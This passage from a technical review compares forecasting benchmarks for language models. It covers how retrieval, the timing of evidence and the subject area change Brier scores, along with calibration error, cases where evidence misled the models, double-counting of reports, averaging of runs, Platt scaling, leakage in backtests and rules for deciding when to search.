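Suppose the evidence points to the right outcome in 70 of 100 markets and the wrong one in 30. A forecaster who always gives 0.7 to the side the evidence favors has a Brier score of $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$, a little better than the 0.25 for always saying 0.5. If the benchmark keeps only the 70 markets with correct evidence, the same forecaster scores 0.09. The measured gain from reading the evidence grows from 0.04 to 0.16 even though the forecaster is no better.

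Qwen3-32B judged the evidence and was also the model that later gained the most. The test may therefore favor markets where that particular model rated the evidence as convincing.

Ye and colleagues also balanced the outcomes, although 83% of the markets in the pool had resolved no. Balancing prevents a model from scoring well by always predicting no, but it also penalizes forecasts that reflect how often such markets resolve no. A constant forecast of 0.17 would score about 0.14 on the original pool and 0.35 on the balanced set. Models without retrieval rely on general knowledge like this base rate, so balancing probably hurts their scores more.

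Hindcast shows that small models can use good evidence when it is available, but its gains are a poor estimate of how much retrieval would improve accuracy on questions chosen without regard to the archive or the outcome.

### How much newer evidence helps

A forecaster can also become more accurate by searching later, when more evidence is available. The three studies that varied the forecast date seem to differ on how much this helps.

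Ye and colleagues tested forecasts made at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the time between a market's opening and its resolution. For Qwen3-8B, retrieval improved the Brier score by 0.040 at the earliest date and 0.044 at the latest. The improvement was similarly flat for Ministral-8B, the other model they tested. They conclude that the benefit of retrieval levels off early.

A simpler explanation is that the archive ends on 31 January 2026, and most of the markets closed after that. In the main experiment, the forecast date was typically 23 days before the market closed. For a market that opened in January and closed in March, moving the forecast date from February to March adds no new documents, so the agent's forecasts can hardly improve.

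Chi and colleagues found in WorldReasoner that newer evidence had a large effect. Six models answered questions either halfway through the forecasting period or one day before resolution. In some settings, the models also had to draw a graph of events and their causes before answering. The Brier scores below are averages across models, weighted by the number of questions each model answered. They are approximate because some question types have no Brier score.

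| Evidence | Correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 0.24 |
| Dated search, halfway | 68.8% | 0.20 |
| Dated search and graph, halfway | 64.4% | 0.22 |
| Dated search and graph, one day before | 74.7% | 0.19 |
| Live web after the event | 88.8% | 0.10 |

The 68.8% and 74.7% figures aren't comparable, because only the later forecasts used a graph, which seems to have made the answers worse. With the graph in both cases, moving the date to the day before resolution raised accuracy by about 10 points, as much as adding search did halfway through. The last row isn't a forecast, because the answers were already online.

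TimeSeek tested the same ten models at five points in the life of each market. Lee and colleagues measure accuracy relative to the market price at the time:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{BS_{\text{model}}}{BS_{\text{market}}}$$

A positive value means the model did better than the price. In the table, the gain from search is an average over the ten models.

| Share of the market's life that had passed | Gain in skill from search | Skill of Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
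|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.06 | +0.17 |
| 25% | +0.20 | +0.06 |
| 50% | +0.23 | −0.14 |
| 75% | +0.34 | −0.17 |
| 99% | +1.18 | −0.83 |

Search seems to become about 20 times as valuable by the end, but much of that may come from the scale. The gain in skill is the improvement in Brier score divided by the market's own Brier score:

$$\Delta\,\text{skill} = \frac{BS_{\text{no search}} - BS_{\text{search}}}{BS_{\text{market}}}$$

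Market prices usually get more accurate as the outcome approaches, so the denominator, which is the market's score, shrinks. If the market's score fell from 0.20 to 0.05, an improvement of 0.05 would count as 0.25 at the start and 1.0 at the end. Lee and colleagues don't give confidence intervals, and search made the score worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date.

The last column shows that Claude did better than the market price when a market had just opened and much worse just before it closed. Traders react to news as it arrives, and Claude did not keep up with them using a few searches. So newer evidence probably helps a forecaster, as WorldReasoner suggests, but it improves the market price more.

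### Differences between subjects

The gain from retrieval varies as much between subjects as between models. The three benchmarks in the table measure the gain differently, so their columns can be compared only on whether retrieval helped or hurt. The Hindcast figure is the number of forecasts that retrieval changed from wrong to right, minus the number it changed from right to wrong.

| Subject | FABench, Brier Index points (questions) | TimeSeek, gain in skill | Hindcast, net corrections |
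|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | +2.7 (65) | +0.96 | |
| Finance | +4.3 (77) | +0.07 | +7 (trading and commodities) |
| Technology | +6.3 (27) | −0.03 (with science) | −5 |
| Health | +4.0 (24) | | |
| Culture | +5.4 (16) | | +12 (awards), −31 (entertainment) |
| Sports | +0.6 (17) | +0.39 | +16 |
| Politics | +2.1 (33) | −0.08 | −7 |
| Geopolitics | −0.7 (15) | | |
| Weather | +4.3 (13) | | |

Retrieval improved accuracy on economic questions in both benchmarks that included them, and it helped all ten models in TimeSeek. This is expected, because much of the relevant evidence is public before the figure comes out, as with the UK GDP question.

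Retrieval improved accuracy on politics and geopolitics questions only slightly, or reduced it, in all three benchmarks. Wang and colleagues suggest that geopolitical coverage before the forecast date consists largely of commentary and competing predictions. A lot of this coverage can contain no information that decides the question.

Results for technology and sports differ across the benchmarks. In FABench, models forecasting technology events could read company pages with release plans. Reddit is a better source of rumors than of release schedules, which could explain the loss on technology in Hindcast. It couldn't explain the technology result in TimeSeek, because the models there searched the web. Sports did best with Reddit, where fans discuss teams and players in detail, but gained almost nothing in FABench.

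Any single cell is weak evidence, because most FABench subjects have fewer than 35 questions and TimeSeek has 30 markets per subject. Hindcast's counts leave out Qwen3-32B, the model that gained the most. The large loss on entertainment in Hindcast comes mostly from questions about whether a song would top the Billboard chart, where excited posts by fans misled the models.

Measuring how much search helps in a subject requires comparing forecasts on the same questions with and without it. Poor accuracy in a subject doesn't show that search failed there, because some subjects are harder to predict or have more lopsided outcomes. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions without retrieval. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sports. The four Claude models differed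 from each other much less, with overall scores between 0.183 and 0.192.

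## How retrieved evidence changes calibration, and when it misleads

Retrieval made all eight FABench models more accurate on average, but an accurate forecaster can still state probabilities that are too high or too low. Suppose insurance against a $100 loss costs $15, so it is worth buying only if the loss is more than 15% likely. A forecaster that says 10% when such losses happen 20% of the time will lead the buyer to skip insurance worth having, even if it ranks risks well.

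### Calibration error and the parts of a Brier score

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures this mismatch. Wang and colleagues sort a model's forecasts into ten bins of equal width and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of its questions that resolved yes:

$$ECE=\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in bin $b$, $\bar p_b$ is their average, and $\bar y_b$ is the share of yes outcomes in the bin. A lower ECE is better. ECE doesn't measure how informative the forecasts are, so a forecaster who gives every question the overall yes rate has an ECE of 0.

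The Brier score depends on both calibration and informativeness. To separate them, put all questions with the same forecast $p_k$ in one group. If group $k$ has $n_k$ questions, of which a share $\bar y_k$ resolved yes, and the share across all questions is $\bar y$, then

$$BS=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

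Reliability measures how poorly calibrated the forecasts are, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution in this formula measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, not how a question is settled, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

In the following example, 50 of 100 questions resolve yes. Each forecaster gives a high probability to half of the questions and a low one to the other half.

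| Forecaster | Forecasts | Yes rates | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.6 and 0.4 | 60% and 40% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Search, overconfident | 0.9 and 0.1 | 80% and 20% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Search, calibrated | 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 |

Searching helps the second forecaster distinguish events that will happen from those that won't much better than the first does, which improves its Brier score by 0.08. It gives slightly too much weight to the evidence it finds, which reduces that gain by 0.01. Overall, search greatly improves its Brier score but makes its calibration worse.

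### Calibration on FABench

With both the archive and the screened web available, retrieval lowered the ECE of seven of the eight models. The exception was Qwen3.6-35B, whose ECE rose from 0.125 to 0.139 even though its Brier Index rose by 1.5 points, as in the example. On 287 questions, though, a 0.014 change in ECE could easily be due to chance.

Models with similar accuracy can differ a lot in calibration. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra finished within one Brier Index point of each other, but their ECEs were 0.110 and 0.058. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose 287 forecasts were spread evenly over the ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance alone, so GPT-6 Astra's ECE is no evidence of miscalibration. Claude's ECE is almost twice what chance would produce.

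Calibration may explain the whole difference in accuracy between Claude and GPT-6 Astra. Shifting the forecasts in each bin by that bin's error would lower the Brier score by at least the square of the ECE. Claude's score would fall from 0.181 to 0.169 or less, and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.173 to 0.170 or less. Nobody could have made this correction in advance, because it uses the outcomes, but it suggests that Claude separated likely from unlikely events about as well as GPT-6 Astra did. ECE doesn't show whether Claude was too confident or too cautious, because it treats both kinds of error the same.

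A live test by Alur and colleagues shows how badly calibrated a model can be without recent evidence. In August 2025, the AIA Forecaster made forecasts on 64 markets that closed within days. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Leaked answers can't explain the improvement, because the outcomes weren't known when it made the forecasts. Always forecasting 0.5 would score 0.25, and a calibrated forecaster should do no worse on average. The version without search must have been confident and wrong on many of these questions.

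### Three ways evidence misled the models

Average gains hide the questions on which retrieval made the forecasts worse. Wang and colleagues checked whether the eight models' average Brier score on each question was worse than the 0.25 for always saying 0.5:

| | 0.25 or better with retrieval | Worse than 0.25 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or better without retrieval | 159 | 11 |
| Worse than 0.25 without retrieval | 41 | 76 |

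Before retrieval, the models did worse than a coin flip on 117 questions. Retrieval corrected their forecasts on 41 of these, but misled them on 11 of the other 170 questions. On 28 of the 76 questions that retrieval did not correct, no model beat a forecast of 0.5.

Many of the 87 bad scores with retrieval could be ordinary surprises rather than mistakes. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who said either 0.78 or 0.22 on every question would have a Brier score of about 0.17, close to that of the best model, but would still be on the wrong side of 0.5 on 22% of the questions, or about 63 out of 287.

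Wang and colleagues read the research traces of eight questions from an earlier run to find actual mistakes. They describe one failure of each kind they found, so the cases show how evidence can mislead but not how often. For example, seven of the 11 questions where evidence misled the forecast were about finance, but the published case is about a rocket.

That question was whether India's space agency, ISRO, would launch its uncrewed Gaganyaan G1 mission by 15 September. With only the news archive, no model put the probability of a launch above 0.40. With the screened web, four models put it between 0.50 and 0.75. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 had found a launch window for a ground station that was relayed on social media. They gave it more weight than a newer statement by the head of the program, who expected a launch at the end of 2026 or later. The mission did not launch by the deadline.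 Wang and colleagues suggest that the models give more weight to how specific a claim is than to who made it and when. When the models could search both sources, only the two Qwen models stayed above 0.30.

The second failure was a consensus that turned out to be wrong. The models were asked whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend, and they gave probabilities from 0.72 to 0.99 in every setting. Industry forecasts were well above the threshold. Some models found pessimistic forecasts but treated them as remote possibilities. The film earned $43.1 million, less than any published forecast, so more searching would hardly have helped. But a model could still have reduced its error by allowing for the chance that the industry was wrong. The squared error was 0.52 for a forecast of 0.72 and 0.98 for a forecast of 0.99.

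In the third case, the models applied correct evidence to the wrong event. The question was whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September. Retrieval lowered every model's probability, to 0.35 or less with both sources. The models had retrieved evidence that a gold coin would take months to produce, and they applied that timeline to every Trump coin. The Mint then released a $1 coin on an unannounced fast track. Nobody could have looked up that schedule, but the question covered any coin, so evidence about one coin should have changed the forecasts less.

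### Speculation that looks like evidence

The launch window was at least a concrete claim. A lot of online text before an event contains only hopes and guesses, which Ye and colleagues found can be worse than no evidence. The Billboard chart questions behind their large loss on entertainment are an example.

Most songs never reach number one, and a model without retrieval stayed near that base rate and was usually right. The agent with retrieval found excited posts about any plausible contender and counted them as evidence that the song would reach number one. Its instructions favor evidence that points mostly one way, but fans' enthusiasm also fits that description. The results on markets that stayed open for a long time fit this explanation. Retrieval turned 144 correct forecasts on these markets into wrong ones and only 106 wrong ones into correct ones, perhaps because more chatter had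 built up.

These losses occurred even on markets chosen because the archive seemed to support the actual outcome, so speculation could well cause larger losses on ordinary questions.

The harm from retrieval can be hard to see in a Brier score. With retrieval, one of their models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 60% of questions correctly, down from 66%, yet its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.230. The model made more mistakes but was less confident in them. Before averaging, a wrong answer given with 0.95 confidence adds about 0.90 to the score, as much as three wrong answers at 0.55, which add about 0.30 each. Ye and colleagues conclude that calibration improved, which is the likely explanation, but they don't report a separate measure of it. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only model whose Brier score got worse, also fell from 59% to 51% correct. The researchers suspect that its long chains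 of reasoning left too little room for the evidence.

### Counting one report several times

Good evidence also misleads a forecaster who counts it more than once. The effect is easiest to see with odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the answer is yes divided by its probability if the answer is no.

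Suppose the odds are even and a report has a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds become 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. Now suppose the forecaster finds the same report on five sites and treats the copies as independent. The odds become $2^5=32$ to 1, or 97%. The true probability is still 67%, so the expected Brier scores are:

$$\text{counted once: } \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\approx0.22 \qquad\qquad \text{counted five times: } (0.97-0.67)^2+0.22\approx0.31$$

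The forecaster would have done better to ignore the report and assign a probability of 0.5. More searching makes the problem worse because it finds more copies. On the GDP question, every news article about the April fall repeats a single ONS figure.

A program can delete near-identical pages, as FABench's archive search does, but it will miss ten articles that quote one analyst in different words. Murphy's formula for explicit Bayesian updating instead multiplies the evidence by a factor $\alpha$ below 1. In the example, the right factor is 1/5. When the model rated each search result without any notes on earlier evidence, the best value was 0.05, so the formula worked best when it almost ignored the results. With a summary of the earlier evidence, the best value rose to 0.35, as one would expect if the summary helped the model recognize repetition. But with the full earlier text, the best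 value was 0, which doesn't fit that explanation, and the ratings may simply have been poor.

A more direct remedy is to have the model record each item's original source, its date and the exact event it concerns before weighing it. This would target the mistakes in the ISRO and coin cases as well as repeated reports, although the FABench traces only suggest the remedy and do not test it. Adding up items is a poor substitute. In the tally that Ye and colleagues used to choose their markets, two weak posts count as much as one strong post, so enough posts from fans could outweigh a chart report.

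### Averaging several runs

Averaging forecasts from several runs helps with errors that differ between runs. On 1,610 market questions, Alur and colleagues found that the Brier score fell sharply between one run and five, but only modestly between five and fifteen. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the mean, the median and a mean without the highest and lowest forecasts scored within 0.0004 of each other.

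Averaging can't correct an error that every run shares. All eight models favored the wrong answer on the *Moana* question, so their average did too. An average can also be too cautious. If several runs each find a different piece of good evidence for yes and each forecast 0.7, someone who had seen all the evidence would forecast more than 0.7.

Murphy also tested averaging the logits, or logarithms of the odds, which keeps the combined forecast further from 0.5 when the runs agree. It also reduces the effect of a failed run. If four runs forecast 0.95 and a fifth crashes and counts as 0.5, the ordinary average drops by 9 percentage points but the logit average drops by only about 4. The two methods performed similarly in most other respects.

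### Platt scaling

A developer who knows that a system is consistently too cautious or too confident can correct its final probabilities. The usual method is Platt scaling:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b$$

Here $p$ is the original forecast and $p'$ the corrected one. A slope $a$ above 1 pushes forecasts away from 0.5, and a slope below 1 pulls them towards it. The intercept $b$ shifts all forecasts towards yes or no. Alur and colleagues use $a=\sqrt3\approx1.73$ and $b=0$, which changes 0.6 to 0.67 and 0.9 to 0.98, and makes a forecast on the wrong side of 0.5 worse. A correction with a positive slope adds no information and keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can improve reliability but not resolution.

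Alur and colleagues say language models hedge too much, probably because of training on human feedback. One model was asked whether a swimming record that had stood for 14 years would survive another month. It calculated that the record's chance of surviving any given week was above 99%, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. Averaging ten runs can add to this caution.

On the 498 questions, scaling improved the AIA Forecaster's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, mostly by adjusting forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. The complete system also scores 0.1076, so part of the improvement may come from its supervisor, which accounts for 0.0015 on its own. Scaling also improves human forecasts, with a best slope of 1.72 for the superforecasters, so a fair comparison has to scale both. The AIA Forecaster kept its lead when Alur and colleagues did this.

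Murphy found no clear gain from Platt scaling for BLF with Gemini 3.1 Pro. His method even favored the correction, because the data used to fit it could include the same question at another date. Several differences between the systems may explain the result:

- Half of BLF's questions came with a market price, which is usually well calibrated already. Only 76 of the AIA Forecaster's 498 questions came from markets. In early tests with another model, Kimi K2.5, scaling gained BLF 1.5 Brier Index points without the market price and only 0.7 with it.
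- BLF combined its runs by averaging logits, so its forecasts were probably less cautious to begin with.
- BLF tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on DBnomics series. A single slope can't correct both. Murphy tried a separate offset for each source, but an offset moves all of a source's forecasts in the same direction and doesn't change how extreme they are.

The two findings are also statistically compatible. The AIA Forecaster's improvement was about one Brier Index point, which Murphy could easily have missed with 400 questions. A developer should therefore test for miscalibration before correcting it, rather than assume that every model hedges.

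A correction fitted on one set of questions may not suit another. When Alur and colleagues fitted the slope and intercept on an older benchmark, they got a little over half of the improvement, with a score of 0.1104. Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, fitted corrections on ForecastBench questions from July 2024 and applied them to questions from October 2025. The Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.188 with one correction for all questions, and to 0.200 with separate corrections for each source. These forecasts came from simple formulas, but language model forecasts face the same danger. The more parameters a correction has, the more it fits patterns in the old questions that don't hold for the new ones.

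### How leaks spoil a correction

Leaks in a backtest can make a fitted correction harmful. Suppose that in live use, 70% of the events to which a system gives a probability of 0.7 happen. In a backtest, faint hints of the outcomes leak into the evidence, and the system adjusts too little for them, so 85% of the events it gives 0.7 happen. Platt scaling fitted to these results would have a slope of about 2 and turn 0.7 into 0.85. In live use, where the hints are absent, this correction would worsen the expected Brier score on these questions from 0.21 to 0.23.

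Leaks that reveal the answer outright have a similar effect. A model that has read the result assigns it a probability of 0.99 and is right, which makes confident forecasts look more reliable than they are. If the model's forecasts near 0.95 come true only 85% of the time without leaks, the leaked answers can hide this, and the developer sees no reason to reduce the system's confidence.

Alur and colleagues take their slope of $\sqrt3$ from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it. Leaks therefore can't affect the correction, but they can still affect the test of whether it helps. Scaling with this slope improves the squared error of a correct forecast by at most about 0.058. If leaks affected 3.1% of the forecasts, as estimated earlier, they could account for about 0.002 of the measured gain of 0.0064, and most of the gain would remain. With the open model that found later information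 in 17% of its queries, a test of recalibration would have been nearly uninformative.

The safest data for fitting a calibration correction are live forecasts that have since resolved. Forecasts made from a frozen archive are next best, provided the search ranking uses no later information and the model doesn't remember the outcomes. The retrieval setup should also match the one used in practice, because models with and without search need different corrections. Pushing forecasts away from 0.5 makes sense when they rest on good evidence. This correction may partly explain why the AIA Forecaster scored 0.361 without search, if it was active in that test.

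### When to search

Some questions need little searching because history or a market price already provides a good forecast. In the paper on when agents should reason, Wang turned this idea into a set of rules called ReliabilityRoute:

| Situation | What controls the forecast |
|---|---|
| The series has enough comparable past periods, and the question resolves within 400 days | How often the series rose over periods of the same length |
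| A market or crowd forecast is available and not close to neutral | A cautious combination of forecasts that includes it |
| Neither applies, and the search results are strong and mostly agree | The search results |

On 1,077 forecasts for October 2025, the rules never selected search. Their Brier score was 0.1846, compared with 0.1876 for relying on history throughout, and the difference was not statistically significant. The better Brier score again came with worse calibration, with a calibration error of 0.065 compared with 0.024.

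Over 16 sets of questions from 2025, the same fixed rules averaged 0.1867, slightly worse than the 0.1841 from always using history alone. A version that adjusted its thresholds after each set scored 0.1839, which is practically no improvement over history alone.

Wang's tests support calculating the historical frequency first whenever a question has one. They don't show that live search is useless, because "search" in these tests covered only evidence stored with the benchmark and past values of the series, and a formula combined the results. An agent that reads news could find evidence that wasn't in the formula's inputs.

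Even with knowledge of the outcomes, choosing the best method for each source would have scored 0.1844 in October, barely better than the fixed rules. Choosing the best method for each question would have scored 0.1196, but nobody could achieve this in practice, because one of several forecasts will often be close to the outcome by luck.

An agent should also decide how far to move its forecast based on what its search finds. On a Billboard question, it could start from the share of similar songs that reached number one and then look for sales and streaming figures. If it finds only fan excitement, it should keep its starting forecast.
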